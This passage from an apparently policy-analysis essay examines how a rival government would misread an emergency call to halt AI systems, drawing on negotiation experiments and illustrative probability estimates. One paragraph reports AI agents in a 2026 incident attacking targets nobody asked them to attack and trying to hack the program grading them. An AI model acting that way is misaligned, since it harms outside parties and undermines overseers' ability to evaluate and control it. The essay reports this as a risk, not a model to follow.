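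The order of the steps may matter as well as their number. In a working paper, Han asked Americans to imagine China easing military tension in the South China Sea in 2028. Four groups read about the same total amount of cooperation, in a steady, erratic, rising or falling pattern. Their answers depended on more than whether China had cooperated. If the pattern matters, a government that opens with its largest gesture and follows it with smaller ones may undo some of the first gesture's effect.

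Osgood's scheme lets the proposer choose the steps, and a suspicious recipient will assume that the proposer picks the concessions that matter least to it. Ross suggested instead that the proposer list several concessions it is willing to make and let the recipient pick which comes first. The recipient cannot then conclude that the proposer withheld the better option, as the Stanford students seem to have concluded about the divestment plan they were not getting.

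The selection model gives a rough value for a menu of options. Suppose the proposer lists three unrelated options that would all benefit the proposer, and the recipient can tell which is best for itself.

| Correlation of interests | Value to the recipient of a single offer | Value of the best of three |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.80 | −0.33 |
| −0.5 | −0.40 | +0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.85 |

When two sides' interests are partly opposed, letting the recipient choose among three options can turn a deal it should refuse into one it should accept. Between complete opponents, every option still harms the recipient. The gain also disappears if the options are nearly identical, or if the recipient has no time to compare them and picks at random.

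Nobody appears to have tested offering adversaries a menu of proposals. The obvious experiment would be to repeat the divestment study with a third group of students, who would choose between the two plans and then rate how much they valued the one they picked.

### Explaining the motive

The nearest experiment tested a smaller step, telling people that their own views had shaped an offer. Ward, Disston and colleagues (2008), in *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, argue that the recipient of a concession has to answer "Why this concession?" and "Why now?" If the proposer doesn't explain, the recipient will supply an explanation, and between enemies it will probably be unflattering to the proposer.

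Researchers recruited 39 students who strongly favoured legalising marijuana. Each student rated ten compromise plans and then faced an opponent of legalisation who was working for the researchers. The opponent offered a plan that the student had just rated as somewhat attractive. Some students heard that the opponent had changed the offer in response to their comments in discussion, while others heard that the opponent had settled on it beforehand. In the first group, 63 per cent accepted the plan, compared with 40 per cent in the second.

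The students who received the acknowledgement liked the opponent more and were readier to accept the plan, but they did not find it more attractive. An acknowledgement can therefore help a proposer win agreement without correcting the other side's misreading of the terms.

The result is also fragile. The percentages represent 12 of 19 students and 8 of 20, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The gap became statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the students' initial views, which happened to be stronger in the group that received the acknowledgement. The acknowledgement was also false, because the researchers had chosen the plan. A government caught making a false acknowledgement would confirm its rival's suspicions, so it would need to have actually changed something.

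Ross's more demanding suggestion is that a proposer openly state the pressures behind its offer. In the model, this could help a recipient that reasons well, because pressure changes which plans a proposer will offer. A proposer satisfied with the status quo will offer only plans that benefit it. One that is losing money or facing a danger will also offer plans that are somewhat bad for it, as long as they are better than no deal. If the pressure is worth one standard deviation, the average offer's value to the proposer falls from 0.80 to 0.29, and a completely opposed recipient should reduce its discount by the same amount. If the pressure is worth two standard deviations, the discount almost disappears.

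Admitting hardship weakens the proposer's bargaining position. A recipient that believes the admission knows that the proposer would settle for less, and may hold out for more or wait. Dulles read the Soviet offers of 1955 as a sign of economic strain and recommended more pressure, so a frank Soviet statement about the cost of arms would have strengthened his argument. The recipient may also doubt the admission, since a government planning a trick can claim hardship as easily as an honest one. Evidence would make the claim more credible, but it may be what the proposer least wants a rival to see.

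### Making agreement less threatening

People may resist an enemy's offer partly because of what accepting it would imply about themselves. Psychologists have tried to ease this concern with self-affirmation, in which people reflect on a value that matters to them but is unrelated to the dispute, such as friendship. The idea is that someone who feels secure in one part of life can more easily make concessions in another.

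*Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another* (Ward, Atkins and colleagues, 2011) reports two role-play studies in which a student bargained with a professor over the rewards for a joint project. Students normally thought less of a concession the professor had offered than of one he had not. Self-affirmation significantly reduced that tendency in both studies. The second study also found that better mood, distraction, a sense of deserving more and a kinder view of the professor's motives did not explain the effect. Self-affirmation is the only remedy here that experimenters have tested directly against reactive devaluation, and they tested it on students bargaining with a professor they had no reason to hate.

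Earlier work suggests that affirmation can backfire. In *Bridging the Partisan Divide* (Cohen, Sherman and colleagues, 2007), people negotiated over abortion law. Affirmation made them concede more when the researchers had reminded them of their convictions, or of the importance of staying true to them, but it made them less flexible when the researchers had stressed the goal of compromise instead.

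In their pilot study, the effect of writing about a personal value also depended on the setting. Students read a report that partly blamed American foreign policy for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and patriotic students rejected it more than unpatriotic ones did in three of the four conditions. The difference disappeared when the experimenter wore an American flag pin and the students had written about living up to a personal value. When the experimenter wore a white lab coat and the students were told to be rational, what they had written about made no difference. The comparison group had written about failing to live up to a value, so part of the effect may come from that exercise harming them rather than from the other exercise helping.

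Foreign ministers negotiate with a flag on the table, which resembles the condition in which affirmation worked. But an adviser who opens a crisis meeting by urging compromise may create the condition in which affirmation did not work. No one has tested affirmation on officials in either condition, and a proposer could hardly ask its rival's leaders to complete an affirmation exercise such as writing about friendship.

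In the experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, perspective taking often pushed people towards escalation. Casler and Groves (2021) found a milder effect in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, where 4,788 Americans considered a treaty that would require the United States either to cut carbon emissions or to stop making tactical nuclear weapons. Having some respondents first take the perspective of the leader of China or India barely changed average support for the treaty, although it had a larger effect on independents and moderate Republicans. In their summary for The Journal of Politics, Casler and Groves write that perspective taking worked mainly by making people feel warmer towards the other country, with little sign of strategic thinking.

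The two experiments are consistent if the exercise works by making people feel warmer toward the other side. That may lead someone asked about a treaty to think a little better of the partner, while someone asked about a military threat still has to imagine what a frightened or ambitious rival might do next. A request to halt dangerous systems involves both a treaty and a threat, so nobody can say in advance whether the exercise would help or hurt. The treaty experiment also did not say who had proposed the treaty, so it did not measure whether people judge a proposal differently depending on its source.

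A proposer can also give up something that matters to the recipient but has no monetary or military value. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises the researchers described, and some were absolutists, who would not trade the land or right in question for any benefit to their people.

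A third of each sample read a plain peace deal, and another third read the same deal with an added benefit, such as a billion dollars a year or a life free of violence. The rest read the plain deal plus a gesture by the other side. In one version for the students, Palestinians would recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and Israel in turn would recognise the Palestinians' right to a state and apologise for the wrongs done to them.

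The added benefit reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, it increased anger and support for violence, while the symbolic gesture reduced both.

| Absolutists | Share of their sample | Reaction the researchers measured | Odds after a symbolic gesture, relative to the plain deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian students | 54% | Intense anger and disgust | 0.52 |
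| Israeli settlers | 46% | Intense support for a violent response | 0.25 |
| Palestinian refugees | Over 80% | Joy at news of a suicide attack | 0.52 |

If 16 per cent of a group had reacted with intense anger to the plain deal, an odds ratio of 0.52 would bring that down to about 9 per cent. The gestures did not seem to make participants more confident that anyone would carry out the deal, which counts against the explanation that an apology reduces anger by making it harder for a state to go back on the deal. The study found less anger, but it does not show that absolutists would have voted for the deal.

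Ginges and his co-authors mention obtaining a nuclear weapon as something people might come to hold sacred. If a government or its public came to see its AI programme that way, an offer to pay for lost work would make a restraint proposal less acceptable. If the government saw the programme as an investment, the same offer should help. The proposer would have to know how the recipient sees its programme.

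### Calling the outcome a victory

A government that accepts restraint has to explain it at home, and the most effective explanation may be that the other side lost. In the Jerusalem survey, some respondents read that the Palestinian leadership had conceded shared sovereignty over the holy site, and others read that it had forced Israel to accept shared sovereignty. The terms were identical, but approval was 24 per cent in the first group and 48 per cent in the second. The statistical model predicts 17 per cent support when the plan is presented as a Palestinian concession without religious endorsement, and 51 per cent when it is presented as a Palestinian victory with that endorsement.

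These figures come from the 36 per cent of people approached who agreed to answer and took in the description. They resembled the rest in age, sex and education but may have been calmer about Jerusalem. The published version, *Concessions for Concession's Sake* (Assouline and Trager, 2021), adds a sample of Jewish Israelis and narrows the claim. The defeat framing affected approval only when the researchers had first primed respondents, that is, prepared their state of mind. This fits the theory behind both versions, in which people who feel humiliated by a rival want to see the score settled.

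The other side can also hear how a settlement is described, and Assouline and Trager warn that a description that helps with one public may repel the other. If Israelis reacted as the mirror image of the Palestinians in the survey, then whichever government claimed to have forced the other to agree, 48 per cent of one public and 24 per cent of the other would approve, and the settlement would have a majority in neither.

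*Win-Win Deescalation* (Koo and Quek, 2024) reports a trade-war experiment in which American claims of a win could undercut Beijing's effort to build public support for de-escalation. Claiming no win may be safest abroad, but a government that did so would give up the kind of domestic reward seen in the Jerusalem survey.

Quek summarises a related experiment that Kohama, Tago and Quek (2024) ran in Japan about the country's real dispute with China. Ways of backing down that reduced a leader's losses at home generally did not repair the country's reputation abroad. Leaders should therefore not expect an explanation written for one audience to reassure the other.

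In another experiment, Quek (2022) examined how a rival can give a state an excuse to retreat from a public commitment. Reassurance from the rival reduced the public backlash against retreating, as did an appeal to shared norms. A counterthreat also reduced it, perhaps because the public forgives a leader who avoids a worse danger. That result is in tension with the finding that American military threats made Chinese respondents less willing to accept a concession. Of the three approaches, only reassurance carries no risk of starting a spiral.

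Arguing that a deal will last is an alternative to claiming victory. In the Israeli telephone experiment on the Geneva Accords, people tended to favour a deal that both publics viewed alike, but this tendency disappeared once the analysis controlled for how far they believed the deal would be carried out. The researchers suggested that a government whose people dislike concessions might do better to publicise both sides' disappointment than to present the deal as a success.

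That advice is still a suggestion. The researchers asked every participant whether the agreement would be successfully implemented, so they had no comparison group to show whether raising the question changes votes. The belief that the accords were good for Israel also predicted votes much more strongly than the answer to that question did. The advice depends on both sides looking equally unhappy, which contradicts the victory framing, where one side has to look beaten. If a government tried both, anyone who compared its speeches would notice the contradiction.

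Other remedies also conflict, though less obviously. A first step that requires sacrifice earns trust only if the recipient knows who made the sacrifice, so the proposer cannot also attribute the proposal to a neutral party. Admitting that hardship forced the step honestly answers "Why now?" but weakens the step as evidence of goodwill, because a hard-pressed expansionist might have done the same. A proposer that credits the recipient's arguments for its change of mind also gives its own hard-liners a statement to use against it.

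### What can be done in hours

None of these experiments set a deadline or checked whether the effect lasted a week, so any ranking of the remedies by speed is a judgement. The quick remedies mostly involve wording. Within an hour, a proposer can say why it is acting now, acknowledge a concern the recipient has already raised, and promise not to claim victory. It can also stop its own systems before it asks for anything. Of these remedies, only the acknowledgement has been tried on people facing a live offer, and there were 39 of them.

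Self-affirmation also takes a few minutes, but the government receiving the proposal would have to do the exercise itself, and it won't start during an emergency if it has never rehearsed. Perspective taking is just as quick, but its effects are too unpredictable to rely on.

Osgood's scheme takes months. In the earlier example, an official who at first saw a 20 per cent chance that a rival was a security seeker needed three friendly acts to raise that estimate to 67 per cent. If intelligence services take a month to confirm each act, that takes three months. Trusted endorsers take at least as long to find. The muftis could sway opinion because Palestinians already knew them, but a scientist whom the recipient's leaders first hear of on the day of the warning will not sway them. A neutral body also needs a track record before leaders will put much trust in what it says.

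A menu takes time to write, so it is worth preparing in advance. Two rivals could agree in a calm year on a list of first steps that either might ask of the other, and on the checks for each step. An urgent message would then only need to name a step. Neither side would know while drafting whether it would later be the proposer or the recipient, so neither would gain by including a step that hurt only the recipient. The recipient would then have much less reason to ask whom the plan favours, though it would still have to decide whether the danger was real.

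## How strongly a rival would misread an AI emergency halt call

Without a list agreed in advance, the recipient of a halt call has to judge simultaneously whether the danger is real and whom a halt would favour, relying mainly on its rival for information about both. Arms-control negotiators have rarely faced these conditions.

### How a halt call differs from an arms-control offer

| Feature | Arms-control offer | Emergency halt call | Effect on the discount for a hostile source |
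|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Weapons that satellites and inspectors can count | Test results and logs that the proposer holds | Raises it |
| Time to judge | Months or years | Hours | Raises it |
| Checking compliance | Inspectors can watch workers destroy a missile | A copy of the system can run unseen elsewhere | Raises it |
| Price of making the proposal | Usually commits the proposer to give something up | Very little, unless the proposer has already stopped | Raises it |
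| Danger to both sides | Both would lose a nuclear war | Both may run systems with the same fault | Lowers it, if the recipient agrees that the danger is shared |
| Testing the claim | No test shows whom a treaty favours | Engineers may be able to reproduce the fault | Lowers it, if there is time |
| Undoing a mistake | Rebuilding missiles takes years | Restarting a system takes hours or days | Lowers it |

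Outsiders may need weeks to find out what happened inside an AI company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its independent account on 26 August, more than six weeks later. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, cites that account in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. A foreign government that had to respond to a halt call by evening would have had only an American company's word for what had happened.

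The short deadline matters because a recipient has less reason to care who wrote a proposal after studying its terms, and a recipient with one evening and a short message has little to study.

Compliance is hard to check because a halt involves several separate claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* lists examples of what inspectors might have to confirm, such as that certain computers are running finished models rather than training new ones, that the model on them passed agreed tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is still building tools for this, and some work for only one kind of claim. Even a visible stop is ambiguous. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, according to Fortune (2026). A foreign analyst who saw only that the service had disappeared could easily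 have suspected a dangerous fault.

A proposer that has not stopped its own systems risks little by telling its rival to stop. If the call proved false, its next warning would be less credible. To make the call, it might also have to claim publicly that its own engineers had lost control of something, which its companies and their investors would dislike. These consequences would deter some false calls, but an expansionist proposer that expected a lasting advantage might accept them.

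Both AI powers also have an obvious motive for a false call. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Chinese officials will ask whether an American call is meant to preserve Washington's lead. American officials will ask whether a Chinese call is meant to gain time to catch up. The motive is weaker for a short halt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. A three-day halt is about 1.5 per cent of that gap and would hardly affect the ranking, but a call with no end date might affect it a great deal.

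A shared danger should reduce the discount most, because it makes the two sides' interests in a halt positively correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the selection model gives a two-in-three chance that the proposal benefits the recipient, whoever sent it. But the recipient has to see the danger as shared. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) summarises an essay on AI risk that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, threatening China's infrastructure. An official who thinks the main danger from AI is its use as an American weapon may take an American warning about runaway systems as a cover story for an attack.

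### How governments received calls to slow AI in 2026

The best-known calls to slow AI in 2026 asked for much less than a halt. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement did not call for a stop or a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company could risk slowing down alone.

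Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

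The reactions to these calls are indirect evidence about an emergency halt call, because governments had weeks to respond and nobody claimed that disaster was hours away.

Beijing's first reaction was hostile. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that Washington seeks "technological hegemony" in AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of fearmongering and vicious competition, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

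The terms of the proposal explain much of what looks like reactive devaluation here. Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. He had also written that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", a line Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese officials did not have to infer a motive from Amodei's nationality, because he had stated one openly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

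Part of the reaction does look like a misreading. As Stan observes, the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy. On the Monday the ministry's remarks appeared, President Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The ministry was right that Washington restricted chip sales, but it was wrong if it took the call to slow down as the American government's position.

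Two days later, the *Global Times* published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts said that Americans who wanted to slow AI and Americans who opposed any moratorium shared the aim of containing China. A rival who draws the same conclusion from a proposal for restraint and from its rejection learns nothing from either, much as Dulles fit both friendly and hostile Soviet acts into one view. The experts' view had some support, since House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on the ground that the United States would lose its edge over China, and Amodei also wanted to stay ahead.

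Americans were suspicious of the proposal too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing also noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both critics pointed to the company's commercial interests, a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on hostility between their countries.

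Trump objected to the effect of slowing down, whoever proposed it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins," which comes close to treating American and Chinese interests as completely opposed. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). Trump had already rejected restraint in September when Americans suggested it, so his opposition in Shenzhen does not seem to have been a reaction to a rival's proposing it. His position resembles Deadlock, so reassurance about China's motives would do little to change it.

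Despite the hostile words of mid-September, the two governments reached an agreement. On 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council calls it AI and says "in November 2026". A government can therefore denounce an American proposal in public and accept a related one within days. Agreeing to this one was easy, though, because a communication channel doesn't require anyone to stop anything.

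US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A few days later, shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

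It is unclear whether the incident channel works yet. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, said the two sides still had to agree on what an AI accident is and which incidents to report. Until they do, officials who receive a halt call may spend their first hours arguing about whether it counts as an incident.

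Gong also rejected the calls to slow down, saying that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he thought should be restricted. A halt call about a specific system that had done either would fit this exception, while Amodei's proposal to slow the whole field did not. Chinese resistance to a narrow emergency call may therefore be weaker than the resistance to slowing AI suggests.

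These reactions cannot show a source gap, because nobody attributed the same proposal to different sources. Ordinary polls cannot show one either. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the NORC research centre in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The question did not attribute a proposal to anyone, so those adults might react quite differently to a call from Beijing. Measuring the gap would take an experiment that describes one halt call and varies only the government that makes it.

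### An illustrative estimate

A rough, illustrative calculation can still show how much a hostile source might matter. The 1986 survey percentages below come from data, and the other starting values are assumptions.

Suppose that before the call the recipient sees a 20 per cent chance that a class of AI systems poses an immediate danger. The proposer would call for a halt 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real. When there is no danger, a neutral proposer, such as a respected international institute, would make a false call 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such situations, the neutral proposer would make 180 calls in the 200 with a real danger and 40 in the 800 without one. Since 180 of these 220 calls would be true, the recipient should be 82 per cent confident after a call that the danger is real.

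In the street survey, approval of the nuclear plan fell from 80 per cent when it was attributed to the analysts to 44 per cent when it was attributed to Gorbachev, which divides the odds of approval by about 5.1. If attributing a halt call to a rival reduced belief in the danger by the same factor, the odds would fall from 4.5:1 to about 0.9:1, or 47 per cent. A recipient that reasoned correctly would reach the same figure if it thought the rival had a 25 per cent chance of making the call when there was no danger.

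Even with this discount, the call raises the recipient's belief from 20 to 47 per cent. The recipient would become less worried, as in the opening example, only if it thought the rival was more likely to make the call when there is no danger than when there is one, which means a false-call rate above 90 per cent.

The figure of 47 per cent has two serious weaknesses. First, a share of respondents is not a degree of belief. When 44 per cent of pedestrians call a plan fair, some may be certain that it is and others certain that it is not, and nobody need be 44 per cent sure. If people's underlying opinions follow a bell curve, the fall from 80 to 44 per cent means that the average opinion moved by about one standard deviation, but the survey does not show how far apart opinions were. If one standard deviation corresponds to 1 on the scale of log-odds, the shift divides the odds by 2.7 and belief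 falls to 63 per cent. If it corresponds to 2, the odds are divided by about 7.3 and belief falls to 38 per cent.

Some of the gap is also reasonable suspicion. Chinese officials have reason to distrust a government that openly restricts their access to chips. American officials have grounds for distrust too. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American AI models, an accusation that China's commerce ministry called groundless. Suppose the evidence supports a false-call rate of 10 per cent for the rival, split evenly between honest mistakes and tricks. The recipient should then be 69 per cent confident that the danger is real. Of the 35-point drop from 82 to 47 per cent, 13 points would be sound inference and 22 would be misreading. If the rival's true rate were 25 per cent, none of the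 drop would be misreading.

### Smaller gaps

The survey's 36-point gap is probably near the top of the plausible range, so repeating the calculation with smaller gaps gives a fairer picture. The table starts from the same 82 per cent and, for the 10-point and 25-point gaps, again assumes 80 per cent approval under a neutral name.

| Gap applied to the call | Odds divided by | Belief that the danger is real | Equivalent rate of false calls |
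|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral proposer) | 1 | 82% | 5% |
| Israeli telephone experiment, 3.6 points | 1.2 | 80% | 6% |
| American news experiment, 9 points | 1.4 | 76% | 7% |
| Low end of the typical source gap, 10 points | 1.7 | 72% | 9% |
| High end of the typical source gap, 25 points | 3.3 | 58% | 16% |
| Street survey, 36 points | 5.1 | 47% | 25% |

The telephone experiment varied the adversary's approval, not the author, so its figure is a loose guide. Thaler's news experiment measured bias alone. Its participants stated degrees of belief, which suits this calculation. The table assumes that the two beliefs, which were 9 points apart, were centred on 50 per cent.

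The typical source gap would leave the recipient between 58 and 72 per cent confident, about 9 to 24 points lower than if a neutral proposer had made the call. The gap is probably nearer 24 points if the proposer has sent no technical details and has not stopped its own systems, and nearer 9 if it has done both. This is a judgement, since no figure in the table comes from a halt call.

A test that the recipient can run itself would matter more than the choice of gap. Suppose its engineers can try to reproduce the fault, and succeed 80 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 5 per cent of the time if it is not. After a success, the recipient would be 99 per cent confident if the call came from a neutral proposer and 93 per cent confident if it came from the rival, with the full 1986 discount. The gap would shrink from 35 points to about 5. After a failure, the recipient's confidence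 would be 49 per cent for the neutral proposer but 16 per cent for the rival, lower than before the call. A proposer should therefore send a test only if it is likely to reproduce the fault on the other side's systems.

A committee's slowness to revise its beliefs could also cause a larger error than suspicion of the source. If a committee gives the call half its proper weight on the log-odds scale, a neutral proposer's call raises its belief to only 52 per cent, 30 points below the correct figure. A 10-point source gap alone would lower the committee's belief by about 9 points. The two together would leave it at 45 per cent, or at 32 per cent with the 1986 gap. The half weight is invented, since nobody has measured how committees respond to a warning.

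### When the discount changes the decision

A lower belief matters only if it changes what the recipient does. Count the cost of halting as 1, and let L be the loss from a real danger if the recipient does not halt. If halting prevents that loss, it pays when

probability of danger × L > 1

so the probability has to exceed 1/L. If the loss would be twice the cost of halting, the threshold is 50 per cent. A neutral proposer's call, at 82 per cent, is enough to justify a halt, but a rival's call, at 47 per cent with the 1986 discount, is not. The discount reverses the decision. None of the smaller gaps in the table would do so, because the source gap has to reach about 33 points before belief falls below 50 per cent.

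If the feared loss is ten times the cost of halting, the threshold is 10 per cent, and the recipient should halt regardless of who makes the call. In this example, though, it should have halted before anyone called, because it already saw a 20 per cent chance of danger. The call could change its decision only if the threshold lay between 20 and 82 per cent, and the proposer's identity would matter only if the threshold lay between 47 and 82 per cent. This narrow range corresponds to a loss of 1.2 to 2.1 times the cost.

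The range changes when the danger comes as a surprise. A government that saw a 20 per cent chance of disaster would probably already be watching its systems closely, so an emergency call may well concern a danger it had thought unlikely. The next table repeats the calculation for lower starting beliefs, using the 1986 discount.

| Belief in the danger before the call | After a neutral proposer's call | After a rival's call | Loss, relative to the cost of halting, for which the source decides the answer |
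|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 47% | 1.2 to 2.1 times |
| 5% | 49% | 16% | 2.1 to 6.4 times |
| 2% | 27% | 7% | 3.7 to 15 times |
| 0.5% | 8% | 2% | 12 to 57 times |

If the recipient initially puts the chance of danger at 2 per cent, a feared loss ten times the cost of halting is no longer enough to make it accept a rival's call, though it would halt for a neutral proposer. At 0.5 per cent, the same is true of a loss fifty times the cost. Discounting a rival's call can therefore do great harm when a danger is both severe and unexpected.

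### The risk of halting alone

The calculation so far assumes that the recipient loses nothing more if the call is a trick. In fact the rival might keep its systems running, and the recipient would then fall behind or leave its networks and armed forces exposed. Let T be the extra loss that the recipient expects if it halts and the call is false, allowing for the chance that the false call is an honest mistake and the rival has stopped as well. Assume too that a proposer that believes its own warning stops its own systems. Halting then pays if

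probability of danger > (1 + T) / (L + T)

| Loss from a real danger (L) | T = 0 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| 50 | 2% | 6% | 18% |

With a loss of ten times the cost, the threshold rises from 10 to 55 per cent when T is 10. A recipient that was 82 per cent confident would still halt, but one at 47 per cent would refuse. The less confident recipient begins to refuse when T reaches about 7. The discount therefore leaves the decision unchanged only if halting alone is not too dangerous.

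The recipient is less likely to believe the danger is real when the call comes from a rival than when it comes from a neutral institute. T is also higher for a rival, which has AI systems of its own with which to exploit the halt. The recipient would use a threshold near 10 per cent for a warning from the institute and might reasonably use 55 per cent for the same warning from a rival. Even if it believed both equally, it could therefore heed the institute and reject the rival, because it would stand to lose more by halting for the rival.

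T depends mostly on how long the halt lasts and what the recipient has to switch off. ChinaTalk estimates that restrictions lasting much longer than a few days would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Lost research time should therefore add little to T in a short halt. Switching off systems that defend banks or military networks could add much more, because an attacker might need only an hour. A call to halt training but leave these defences running would be easier to accept, though it would not help if the defences themselves were faulty.

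Leaders may also feel that they have less margin than they do. Qian found that people in Washington wanted a larger lead over China before they would feel comfortable with pacing, but none of them could say how large. She argues that Americans keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations have consistently put its models behind, and attributes this more to anxiety than to China's capabilities. An American government this anxious would treat a Chinese call as if T were large, and could refuse a halt even if its own figures showed enough margin to accept one.

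The proposer can lower T by stopping its own systems first and naming a date when the halt would end. Letting the recipient check that the proposer has stopped lowers T further, but the two governments would need to have prepared for such checks, since an hour after a halt call arrives is too late to start designing them. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.
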